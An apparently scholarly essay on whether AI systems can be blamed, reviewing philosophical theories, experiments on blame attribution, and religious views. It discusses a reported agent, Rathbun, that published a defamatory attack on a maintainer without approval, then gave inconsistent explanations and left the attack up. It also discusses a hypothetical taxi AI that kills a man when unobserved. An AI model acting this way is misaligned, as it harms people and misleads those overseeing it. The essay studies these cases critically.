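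Their main example is Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He has learned that he earns more by driving fast and by breaking traffic rules when nobody is watching. One night he comes upon a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive round the man, turning back would take time, and his passengers are deep in conversation, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same lessons. It detects the man and that nobody is watching, calculates that driving on is the most efficient option, and does so. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent, it is hard to see why Tesber isn't blameworthy too, unless a car can be called "indifferent" only as a figure of speech.

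To argue that it is more than that, Altehenger and colleagues borrow a theory from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who explain quality of will by what an agent wants for its own sake. A desire is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on some further desire. On this theory, an agent is blameworthy for an act if either of these explains it:

- an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad
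- the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good

The explanation of the act must involve the agent's reasons, which roughly means that the act makes sense as a way of getting the most of what the agent wants. This excludes landmines because, although they have no desire to spare people, they have no other desires either.

An agent can want only part of what is right, such as telling the truth, relieving suffering or avoiding killing. It can also want the whole, which would be maximising happiness if utilitarianism were true. Tesber wants only profit, so it lacks all of these desires, whichever moral theory is correct. A combat drone that wanted to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets, would show ill will, which is worse than lacking these desires.

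### Whether a taxi can want anything

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories. On the standard functionalist theory, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber wants profit in this sense. A critic might object that Tesber has no beliefs because real beliefs help to produce speech, but that test would also deny beliefs to babies, most animals and people with severe aphasia. On a related theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour. Design or learning can give a machine's state that function, much as evolution can give it to an animal's.

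Arpaly and Schroeder themselves favour a reward theory. When Louis dances with Ella and answers her step correctly, she smiles. Her smile triggers a learning signal in his brain that strengthens the link between seeing that step and making that reply. On this theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way. Reinforcement learning has the same structure, so a taxi that learned from its takings would want profit. The last theory identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. The paper leaves open whether a machine could have such dispositions, because nobody knows which physical properties feeling depends on.

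This reasoning works well for Tesber but less well for language models. The reward theory requires a working reward system, which Tesber has by stipulation. A finished language model's weights normally stay fixed, so the theory seems to imply that the model has no desires while it runs. Anyone who wants to blame a model like those behind Rathbun therefore has to combine Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of blame with someone else's theory of desire. That position is coherent, but it has less support than the agreement among theories suggests.

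### Blame for something missing

Arpaly and Schroeder say that an absence can explain an act only if the missing cause would have made a difference in nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could fairly easily have gone. In their example, a harvest fails, and the crops would have survived if the rains had come. They would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody thinks the aliens' absence explains the failed harvest. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber's case meets the requirement because its programmers could have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned one in a better environment, and then it would have stopped.

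They use the same condition to answer the objection that their theory makes far too many creatures blameworthy. Dogs and toddlers also lack an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people. But biology prevents them from having one, so no nearby possible world contains a dog with that desire, and its absence doesn't explain what the dog does.

This answer is weak because it makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend partly on how easily its programmers could have built something better, which is a fact about the programmers. A manufacturer might easily have given a robot vacuum cleaner a desire to avoid hurting cats, but few people would call the vacuum cleaner callous for running over a cat's tail. The condition may also excuse people whom the authors want to blame. In reply to the worry that Travis might be a psychopath, they note that several philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in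 the attributability sense. But if a psychopath's brain makes concern for others as remote a possibility for him as it is for a dog, his lack of concern wouldn't explain his act either. They could reply that a world with a reformed psychopath is still closer to ours than one with a conscientious dog, but nobody has a way to measure that distance.

Their fallback argument is better. They say that even if the theory did blame toddlers and dogs, this would matter less than it seems to, because attributability blame is so mild. A three-year-old who smashes her brother's toy is already responsible in this sense, since the act shows her jealousy. But if this kind of blame is that mild, the conclusion that Tesber is blameworthy is much more modest than the word suggests.

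They rely on the same modesty when critics call their conclusion too counterintuitive to accept. Saying that a car showed a lack of good will, and disapproving of it, doesn't commit anyone to punishing the car. They add that if the conclusion really is absurd, then either an interesting theory of blame or some influential theories of desire must be false, and philosophers would want to know that. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to think of a robot taxi. Another critic might say that blaming machines could be useful whether or not they are blameworthy. They accept this, but hold that blaming a machine that isn't blameworthy would still be unfitting, like amusement at a joke that isn't funny.

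The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots resemble manipulated people, because engineers gave robots their goals and values. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would still be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him that way. His history might make it unfair to punish him, but it wouldn't change what his act showed about him. That seems right for attributability, but it doesn't settle whether his victim's family could fairly resent him.

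### Evil without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the question of desire. They judge a system at a level of abstraction, which is a chosen set of features to observe. To count as an agent at that level, the system must respond to its surroundings and be able to change both its state without a stimulus and the rules by which its state changes. An observer then sets a moral threshold on some of the observed features. The agent is good if all its acts respect the threshold and evil if any act violates it.

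A hospital program might set drug doses and adjust its methods as it learns. If the threshold is the maximum safe dose, one overdose makes the program evil in this technical sense. Floridi and Sanders hold that such a program is accountable, as the source of a wrong, but not responsible. They use "accountable" in a much weaker sense than Shoemaker does, since being accountable in their sense doesn't make resentment or a demand for amends fitting.

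Agency depends on the level of description, so two observers can reach different verdicts on the same system. A reader of Rathbun's blog sees a contributor who changes its behavior, while an engineer with full access may see a fixed function reading a changing file. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between people and computers, and considers whether an agent that rewrites its own program could free its designer from responsibility. That question matters more than whether the system is called an agent. Even Keshet, who thinks a model's words mean nothing to it, could agree that a program was the source of a harm, so this argument reaches its conclusion partly because it sets a low bar for moral agency.

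### Companies as a precedent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that some organisations are responsible in their own right, and that AI systems could be too. He uses the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company that ran the ferry sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

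An obvious reply is that a company is only its members, so they must carry all the blame. List points to formal results which show that a group's view on a question need not match what most of its members think about that question. A committee of three can illustrate this:

| | Does the ship need repairs? | Must a ship in need of repairs stay in port? | Must this ship stay in port? |
|---|---|---|---|
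| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. To act consistently, the committee has to go against most of its members on at least one question. If it sticks to its first two answers, it will keep the ship in port, though only Ann thinks it should.

List has no similar theorem for AI but doesn't think one is needed, because people cause what an AI system does without being parts of it. Parents shape their children too, but people don't normally hold them responsible for what those children do as adults.

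List keeps the usual three conditions for responsibility (agency, knowledge and control) and holds that meeting all three is enough. The agency has to be moral, which for List means that the system can judge its choices as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. A machine that fails these conditions is not responsible just because there is no one else to blame, any more than a hurricane is. A company can meet them through procedures such as ethics committees, and outsiders can then challenge it with moral reasons and expect reasons back. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an agent "conversable".

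In 2021 List thought that existing AI systems did not yet meet the conditions. Language models now discuss moral reasons fluently, but it is harder to show that a system's moral judgements govern what it does. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems meet the conditions or a legal representative takes on their responsibility, with financial guarantees where needed. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality.

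Companies are also an imperfect precedent, because a company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its staff can. In reply, List argues that different mechanisms could produce the same ability. That may be true, but companies don't show it, since every company that can discuss its conduct employs people who can discuss their own.

### Asking a machine for its reasons

When a bank's program refuses a loan, even the engineers who built it may be unable to explain why. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) argues that such decisions leave people cut off from the world around them. Tigard proposes building some devices, such as robotic assistants, to recognise and respond to demands for an answer.

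Altehenger and colleagues cite an article by Tigard as an argument that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense, but Tigard is more cautious. Tigard grants that true answerability depends on distinctly human capacities, and offers only a technological counterpart. Tigard also finds it implausible that a machine's behaviour could express an underlying character, as Tesber's is supposed to. In another article, *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard describes ways of holding machines responsible and admits that they differ from the responsibility people ascribe to one another.

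In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) applies answerability to nursing. If a nurse injures a patient, the patient may demand an explanation because his interests are at stake. Other residents may ask too, because they need to be able to trust the staff. The degree of blame then depends on the moral quality of the explanation. "I didn't mean to hurt him, and I'm sorry" may lessen the blame, but "Hurting others is fun" won't, even though it is easy to understand.

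Kropf argues that patients can have the same grounds for demanding an explanation from a robot. But a good explanation must also be sincere, and current robots can only minimally approximate sincerity, so Kropf treats them as answerable but not accountable. If a robot makes up a plausible reason after the event, the patient still doesn't know why it acted. *Find the Gap* would direct the demand to the people who design and use such systems, because they, unlike the machines, are moral agents. A patient could reasonably question both the robot and these people.

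### Testing for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, looks at how a system behaves when a norm becomes harder to keep. On this account, an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the norm, while a system that breaks a norm it was never committed to is merely incompetent. Commitment differs from mere conformity in that someone committed to a norm may break it, but accepts criticism and tries to do better.

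Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for commitment. Looking inside a model for a belief that it ought to tell the truth would be simpler, but Fleig-Goldstein considers this infeasible for now because existing methods for detecting beliefs in language models often fail on basic cases such as negated sentences. In the behavioural test, the tester sets a goal and identifies the constraints that limit how well the system pursues it, such as too little memory or time. The tester then changes some of these constraints and checks whether the system still pursues the goal as well as its new constraints allow. A system that keeps doing so by changing its strategy has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity, which Fleig-Goldstein claims is both necessary and sufficient for commitment.

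The test also allows some comparisons of strength. Let *B(s)* be the set of constraints under which agent *s* fails. Then *s* has a stronger commitment than *t* if

*B(s)* ⊊ *B(t)*,

which means that everything that defeats *s* also defeats *t*, and something else defeats *t* as well. A vegan who eats meat only when starving has a stronger commitment than one who also eats it to be polite. But if one gives way only to hunger and the other only to politeness, neither commitment counts as stronger.

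A tester might check whether an AI agent is committed to a rule against publishing private information by cutting its budget, shortening its memory or blocking its usual way of checking a page. A committed agent would find another way to keep the rule, or would publish nothing.

Passing the test is probably not enough, though. On this account, a chess program that searches differently when it is short of time has some commitment to winning, because it adapts to a constraint. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to any end, including winning at chess. But commitment was supposed to involve a readiness to accept criticism, which managing a clock does not require.

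On Fleig-Goldstein's account, Tesber also counts as incompetent rather than accountable, because it has no commitment to avoid killing. Altehenger and colleagues blame Tesber for much the same lack. The two verdicts are compatible, because Fleig-Goldstein's concerns accountability and theirs concerns attributability. Travis is a harder case for Fleig-Goldstein, because he seems to have no such commitment either, yet hardly anyone would excuse him as incompetent. The natural reply is that Travis could hold the commitment even though he doesn't. But then a tester would have to find out what commitments a machine could come to hold, which is much harder than finding out which ones it already has.

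### Half inside the moral community

Wilby argues that an agent can belong to the moral community for some purposes and not for others, and that how much regard for others this requires depends on what the agent has done. Helping a very vulnerable person may take exceptional sympathy, and someone who lacks it isn't to blame for failing to help, but seeing that torture is wrong takes hardly any. A sociopath may therefore have an excuse for minor slights but none for torturing someone.

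The same lower threshold could apply to machines. Wilby distinguishes tools, which are exempt from responsibility, from fully autonomous agents and hybrids. Hybrids have only some of the capacities that responsibility involves. A hybrid might be good at working out how to achieve its goals but have weak empathy. Its weak empathy makes it more likely to do terrible harm, but is still enough to make it responsible for that harm.

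Wilby understands evil as wrongdoing so extreme that it blocks the usual path from blame through remorse to forgiveness. A fully autonomous agent would take part in these practices, while a hybrid can act from outside them. Wilby therefore considers hybrids more liable to evil than fully autonomous systems, and proposes integrating AI systems fully so that they are capable of moral repair.

Much of this follows from how Wilby uses "fully autonomous", which means responsible in all three of Shoemaker's senses, not merely able to act without supervision. A weapon that chose its own targets and cared about nobody wouldn't qualify, so the comparison is no reassurance about such weapons. Morally competent people who love their children and apologise to their neighbours have also taken part in atrocities.

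The lower threshold is more persuasive, but to meet it an agent still needs some regard for others. Tesber has none, so Wilby would presumably exempt it as a tool. Wilby is also inconsistent about which sense of responsibility a machine would lack. Wilby first suggests attributability, but later says that a self-driving car might be answerable and not accountable because its acts didn't come from its "deep self". Wilby had used that same idea to define attributability.

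### What a blameworthy machine would deserve

None of these arguments shows that a machine deserves to suffer. Some philosophers believe in basic desert, the idea that wrongdoers deserve harsh treatment for having done wrong, even if no good comes of it. Altehenger and colleagues take no position on whether AI systems could deserve harmful blame, and they say that attributability blame doesn't license punishment. Tigard thinks that very often nobody deserves retribution for the harm a technology does.

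Even if a machine is blameworthy, that doesn't excuse the people involved. Altehenger and colleagues allow that Tesber's designers and users may also be to blame, and List holds that owners, operators and makers have responsibilities of their own. Blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided. When two people plan a robbery together, having a partner doesn't halve either one's guilt.

### Judging Rathbun

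Suppose Shambaugh's preferred explanation is correct, and Rathbun published its attack without direction or approval.

The case for blaming Rathbun is strongest in the attributability sense of blame. On the functionalist theory of desire, Rathbun wanted to win its dispute, because it was disposed to do what it represented as a way of winning. A strong enough desire not to harm people would have stopped it, and the operator might have given it one by using a different model or a better SOUL.md. So Rathbun seems to meet the conditions that Altehenger and colleagues set, and "vindictive" is a fair description. But the description fits one combination of model and files, and may have stopped being true when the operator switched models. If Rathbun did not represent the false details in the article as false, they show carelessness about the truth but not dishonesty.

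Under Floridi and Sanders's account, Rathbun is easy to judge once someone sets a threshold such as "no personal attacks". Rathbun crossed that threshold, so they would consider it the source of a wrong but not responsible for it.

The evidence for Rathbun's answerability is mixed. Rathbun had much of what Tigard wants engineers to build, since it replied to people, wrote up its reasons and apologised. By Kropf's standard, Shambaugh was entitled to an explanation because the article harmed him. He got several, in the work log, the apology and the later comment, but they don't fit together well. He had no good reason to believe them because he couldn't tell which, if any, matched what produced the attack.

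The case for accountability is weakest. Rathbun arguably met two of List's conditions, because it had access to the relevant facts and could have moved on to another project. It is doubtful that Rathbun had moral agency, since it apologised for the attack but left it online. That doesn't prove it lacked moral agency, because a person who did the same would be more blameworthy, not exempt. The record can't show whether Rathbun failed to act on a moral judgement or was unable to make one that affected its conduct. A test like Fleig-Goldstein's might help, but there is no sign that anyone ran one.

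Wilby's lower threshold doesn't help hold Rathbun accountable either. Publishing a defamatory article is wrong but far less serious than torture, so people could fairly resent Rathbun only if it had something like ordinary regard for others.

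## The case for blaming machines because blame is useful

Even someone who thinks Rathbun can't be accountable might see a point in blaming it. Blame discourages people from repeating what they did, and it shows victims that others are on their side. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether blame could still do this when its target is a machine. Both helped write the defence of blaming Tesber, the ruthless robot taxi, but here they mostly set aside whether machines are blameworthy.

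Altehenger and Menges start from the claim that blame has valuable functions, by which they mean good effects. They argue that if blaming a new kind of target would still have enough of these effects, people have a pro tanto reason to blame it, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. They have in mind AI systems that represent their surroundings, have goals and act on both. They count many things as blame, from open anger to calmly unfriending someone online.

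### Six functions of blame

Retribution is the purpose of blame that carries over least well to machines. Retributivists think it is good in itself that wrongdoers suffer for what they did, and blame usually hurts. Altehenger and Menges reject retributivism, so they don't think much is lost if blaming machines can't serve this purpose. They also doubt that blame could harm a machine, because it would have to cause the machine pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. Current systems probably feel nothing, and any desires they have don't obviously include a desire to avoid blame. Rathbun is a slightly harder case, since an agent that wants maintainers to accept its code loses something when they stop trusting it, though that is hardly the suffering retributivists have in mind.

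Blame can also change what its target does next. A machine would need to recognise blame and learn from it for this to happen. It could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it if they were justified, or it could learn from them directly after training on many examples of blame. Altehenger and Menges see technical difficulties here but no obstacle in principle. They think machines might even be easier to correct than people, who often know they should change and don't, or respond to blame by blaming somebody else, whereas a well-programmed system would do neither. Rathbun evidently wasn't well programmed in this respect, since it answered a routine refusal with an accusation of prejudice. And if a supervisor does the reprogramming, the supervisor is responding to the blame, rather than the machine.

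When you tell a friend that her joke about you was mean, she can explain herself, apologise and perhaps repair the friendship. Altehenger and Menges doubt that anyone can have this kind of conversation with a current AI system, even a chatbot, because it can't explain how it reached its decision and may not be able to ask for forgiveness. But people also discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who are dead and can't reply. Those discussions help the living to understand moral reasons and avoid similar wrongs. People could discuss a self-driving car that puts its customers' speed above pedestrians' safety for the same purpose.

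Protesting against what the dead did puts on record that their victims deserved better, even though the dead can't hear it. A pedestrian can protest against the car's priorities in the same way, whether or not the car understands. Blame also signals what the blamer values. If a colleague tells a racist joke and you object, bystanders learn what you stand for and the victim learns that you are on their side. Much blame never reaches its target, as when people complain about someone who has left the room. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a diner who objected would show solidarity with the customers who had to wait, even if the objection meant nothing to the robot.

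Conversation, protest and signalling still work when the target is a machine because they depend so little on the target, but this also weakens the argument. Slaveholders and Nazis can't answer now, but they were people who could have understood what was wrong with their conduct, and those who blame them usually have this in mind. Nobody has shown that the car could ever have understood what was wrong with its conduct. The diner could also show solidarity by complaining to the restaurant's owner, who chose the robot and can get rid of it. So these benefits are a reason to condemn what the machine did, but a weaker reason to condemn the machine itself.

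The sixth function comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On his view, to blame someone is roughly to judge that they have damaged your relationship and to adjust your attitude to them accordingly. Altehenger and Menges use the example of the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, whose duties include drawing up the staff plan. If he did this carelessly, his employer might give the job to someone else. Suppose an AI system replaces the butler and, after a long period of good work, begins to neglect the plan to hunt for bargains online. Its users stop relying on it and order another system. Scanlon allows that people can have relationships with companies and pets, so Altehenger and Menges see no reason to exclude machines.

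The target does matter here, because users have to decide whether to rely on this particular system. But people also stop relying on a car that won't start, and nobody calls that blame. Altehenger and Menges can reply that an ordinary car has no priorities to get wrong. Even so, calmly replacing a system is very different from resenting it, and looks much like Strawson's objective attitude.

### Useful but perhaps mistaken

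Blaming an innocent person is normally unfair, partly because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges argue that if blame doesn't hurt machines, one of the main reasons against blaming the blameless no longer applies, and the benefits might be enough to justify the practice. They don't say that this would make the blame fully appropriate, which would also require the machine to be blameworthy. Their earlier comparison with an unfunny joke applies here too, since you may have an excellent reason to laugh at your boss's joke even if it isn't funny.

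Blame may also lose these benefits if people blame in order to get them. Altehenger and Menges point out that blame is a good guide to someone's values because it is nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. A diner would be faking if they thought the robot no more to blame than a faulty vending machine and got angry with it only to show solidarity. If everyone knew that people blamed machines for this reason, observers would learn little about people's values from it. A sincerely angry diner avoids this problem, but presumably thinks the robot deserves the anger, and may be wrong about that.

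### Blame as conditioning

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, goes further and argues that some robots could be responsible agents, because the human practice of blame demands less than philosophers suppose. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. The man already knew he was breaking a promise, so the resentment doesn't teach him why that is wrong. It does make breaking promises unpleasant, and next time he may turn up just to avoid being resented. Other people will see only that he turned up. They seldom ask why someone did the right thing, and if they did, they might well get a rationalisation. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame work largely by conditioning, and that people are in effect programming one another.

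If that is so, a responsible agent needs only the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require. A robot with this capacity would be responsible and, on Strawson's picture, would belong to the moral community. Blame works on people because disapproval hurts. A robot wouldn't have to feel that hurt, since it might learn from negative reactions through reinforcement learning. Gogoshin distinguishes this capacity from moral autonomy, acting for the moral reason itself. She doesn't expect moral autonomy of robots, and she thinks many people who count as responsible lack it too.

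This is plausible as an account of how children learn, but it has odd results. A good guide dog behaves more reliably than many people, yet hardly anyone would hold it morally responsible for leading its owner into traffic. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility, which excuses the worst offenders. By the same reasoning, the case for blaming Rathbun would become weaker the more often it attacked people.

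Gogoshin concedes that blaming a robot would be incomplete, because the robot can't feel guilty and nobody can really forgive it. This creates what she calls a "blame vacuum", and people may respond by looking for a scapegoat. She proposes institutions that would make amends on behalf of wrongdoers who can't, including some human offenders.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada starts from the same kind of learning but denies that it can produce true responsibility. He considers an agent whose reward function, fixed in advance by a designer or by biology, ranks cheese above grapes. The agent may pick grapes by accident or because it is misinformed, but otherwise it will always pick the cheese. It can't learn to rank grapes higher, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. An agent with a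 bad reward function is in the same position with regard to doing good, so Sripada thinks it isn't truly responsible for the bad things it does. If human beings are reinforcement learners too, which he treats as an open question, then they aren't truly responsible either.

Gogoshin could accept most of this, because people can steer a learner by blaming it whether or not it deserves the blame. But Sripada's example also shows a limit to this. Disapproval might teach the agent to avoid taking cheese in front of people, but the agent would still take it whenever nobody was looking, because it wouldn't have learned that anything matters more than cheese.

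### Is the practice worth extending?

Gogoshin later came to doubt the value of blame itself. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame and argues that people would lose very little as a result, because blame often works badly. It can lead people to behave well only to avoid being blamed, like drivers who keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine rather than to protect pedestrians. It enforces bad norms as effectively as good ones, and it can hinder recovery from addiction. Demands for amends are also hardest on the offenders least able to make them, who are then blamed more for failing.

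She takes her main example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Waller says that managers in Toyota's early factories punished or fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers hid small faults, which grew into large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. Toyota then began to welcome reports of faults and look for their causes in the whole manufacturing process, and it became known for good workmanship. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. Both examples come from an opponent of moral responsibility, and neither separates the effect of dropping blame from the effects of other changes. But frightened workers plausibly do hide faults, and a machine that learned from disapproval might learn to hide them too.

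Gogoshin would rather put the effort in before anyone deploys an AI system, by making sure that everyone with a significant stake in it knows what it does and how often it fails, and agrees to its use. They would then share responsibility for managing the consequences. Nothing like this happened before Rathbun began approaching software projects. Toyota's method also depended on a company that took charge of the faults its workers reported, whereas Rathbun had an anonymous operator who told it to handle things itself.

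### Responsibility laundering

Blaming a machine may let people escape responsibility. A bioethicist warned of this "responsibility laundering" in Truthdig, and the main worry was that making AI agents legal persons would encourage it. The article argues that an agent can simulate regret but can't bear a sanction, repair the damage or live with the aftermath, so a human has to. It proposes that every agent have a publicly named owner who authorises what it may do, can always switch it off, and answers for it even when it exceeds its authority.

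People could misuse ordinary blame in the same way without any change in the law. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may distract attention from a designer or company that is at fault. They reply that other reasons can outweigh the benefits of blaming the machine, so sometimes people should blame only the company. In other cases no human is at fault, so blaming the machine shields nobody. They also think that blaming the machine may occasionally be worth the distraction, for instance when a victim needs immediate support and the real culprit is out of reach.

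These replies are reasonable, but they require people to tell the cases apart, often just after the harm, when they know least about it. A company has an incentive to claim that nobody was at fault in its own case. A culprit may also choose to stay out of reach, as Rathbun's operator did for six days.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Laundering is a danger only if blaming machines reduces the blame that people receive. Experiments can test this by measuring whom people blame and what makes them blame more or less. They can't show whether the blame is fitting, since most people could be wrong about that, as Stuart and Kneer acknowledge in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). They also provide only indirect evidence about whether blame is useful, because they record people's judgements of stories, not the effects of blame.

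Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 US residents a story about a legal offence in medicine or war. They randomly assigned each participant a version in which the culprit was a human, an AI program or a robot, acting either alone or under supervision. On a four-point scale starting at 0, participants' ratings of how much the culprit should be punished averaged 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. Their ratings of responsibility averaged 1.48 for machines and 2.34 for humans. The kind of culprit accounted for about 35% of the variation in responsibility ratings once the effect of supervision was removed (partial η² = 0.35, a large effect).

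Participants wanted to punish machines even though they doubted that punishment would deter the machine or serve as retribution. On a scale from −2 to 2, they averaged −0.75 for deterrence and −0.89 for retribution. They tended to expect that the machine would reform (0.55), but those who expected reform were no keener to punish than others (r = −0.02). A smaller sample of 244, chosen to match the US population, gave similar results.

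This is a problem for the view that people blame machines in order to improve them. If they did, the participants who most wanted to punish a machine should have been those who expected punishment to improve it. Participants who thought punishing a machine would achieve some deterrence or retribution did want more punishment, though the correlations were modest (r = 0.34 for deterrence and 0.28 for retribution). Altehenger and Menges could fairly object that they defend blame, not punishment.

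Stuart and Kneer divided 513 people among twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who spreads a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In some versions a dry season makes many people ill, and in others heavy rain prevents any harm. Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame (partial η² = 0.22), while the type of agent had a small effect (0.04). People were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee did, even when the survey also offered the more cautious phrase "had information".

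In one strange result, a robot that knowingly polluted the water got less blame when people fell ill than when rain prevented the illness, whereas humans tend to get more blame for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once real harm has occurred, people look for a human who is truly responsible. The comparison involved only about 43 people per version and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), so it needs to be repeated. If the result holds up, it eases the worry about laundering but weakens the case for training machines through blame. As Stuart and Kneer point out, a robot that learned from such reactions might come to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm.

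People also blame a machine less when a human has made a mistake alongside it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a computer. In the first of three studies, with 786 participants, people and computers received about the same blame when only one driver had made a mistake. When both had, a human main driver received a blame score of 78 out of 100, and the computer that failed to step in received 53. With the roles reversed, the computer scored 57 and the human 73. When both drivers were computers, each scored about 68, so a computer's score was 11 to 15 points lower when the other driver at fault was human.

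A second study with 779 participants found the same pattern. A third, with 973, found no such difference when the driver had to choose between killing one person and killing five. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver has also made a mistake. Their scores combine blame with causal responsibility, and the later studies also merge ratings of the car with ratings of its makers. The experiments therefore can't show whether blaming the car protects the company, but they suggest that blaming the driver protects both.

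*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compares stories involving only a user and an AI system with stories that add a developer who had ignored evaluation results for profit or had never run evaluations. Adding the developer hardly changed how participants judged the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly when the AI had moderate agency. Participants who gave the AI a leading causal role still held the developer causally responsible. In these stories, then, some blame seems to have shifted from the user to the developer, while the AI's share stayed much the same. This is evidence against laundering, but it is indirect because the comparison varied whether there was a developer, not whether participants could blame the AI.

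Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, did vary that. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two accidents each and to divide the fault among the victim, the company operating the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one accident. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript revised them in quite different ways:

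| | Victim | Operator | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, before | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, after | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, after | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, after | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the operator, and juror B spread it in proportion to the existing shares. Juror C blamed the operator less and the victim and user more. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user received more blame, as with jurors B and C. In 26 of the 97 (27%), the increase was larger than a proportional split would give, as with juror C.

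This is a poor test of laundering in one respect, because the shares had to add up to 100%, so any fault a juror gave the AI had to come from somebody else. Moral blame outside a courtroom doesn't work that way. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. But the results do count against the hope that people will shift blame back to the company once they stop blaming the machine. Juror C's revision would also cost the victim money. Where courts simply deduct the victim's share of the fault from the damages, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

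## Religious views on whether a machine can sin

Religious ideas of wrongdoing usually include the question of whether someone has offended God, which a juror can ignore when dividing the fault for an accident. In the Bible, King David sleeps with Bathsheba and then arranges for her husband, Uriah, to die in battle. In Psalm 51, which tradition presents as David's confession, the speaker tells God, "Against you, you only, have I sinned." David plainly wronged Uriah too, but the psalm is about his relation to God. A machine might have no such relation to damage, in which case it could be blameworthy by every secular standard and still not be a sinner.

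### What sin adds to wrongdoing

In Judaism, Christianity and Islam, an act normally counts as a sin only if the person acted freely, though their theologians have argued for centuries about how human freedom fits with God's foreknowledge. The requirement that the person knew they were doing wrong is less consistent. The book of Leviticus prescribes sacrifices for people who broke a commandment without realising it, so someone may need atonement for an act that most philosophers would excuse.

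Sin also requires a law that applies to the person who breaks it. Jewish law forbids pork only to Jews, so a Christian who eats it breaks no commandment. Secular ethics seldom limits its rules to one group. Most people think cruelty is wrong for anyone who can understand what it is.

Much of Christianity adds that sin is a condition as well as an act. In the view that Augustine made standard in the Western churches, people have been born with a damaged will ever since Adam and Eve disobeyed God, and their particular sins result from it. Eastern Orthodox Christians tend to say that people inherit death and weakness but not guilt. Judaism and Islam generally reject inherited guilt, and the Qur'an says that no soul bears another's burden. A Muslim may therefore object to the claim that a chatbot has inherited sin from its makers because it assumes that sin can be inherited.

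### Only persons sin

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Catholic Church's offices for doctrine and for culture, holds that only a human being, not a machine, is truly a moral agent, because only a human being chooses freely, follows a conscience and accepts the consequences. It traces intellect and free will to the soul, which forms a single nature with the body. It adds that people also learn through bodily experiences, such as an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset, and that a system working only with data has nothing comparable.

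Responsibility must then rest with people. The note reserves "full moral causality" for personal agents, and concludes that people must establish who answers for AI, particularly when a system can learn or others can reprogram it. The people who develop, manage and use a system are responsible for it, and users still answer for the power they delegate. On this view, Rathbun's operator can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. The agent also never owed Shambaugh anything, so retraining it couldn't settle a debt to him.

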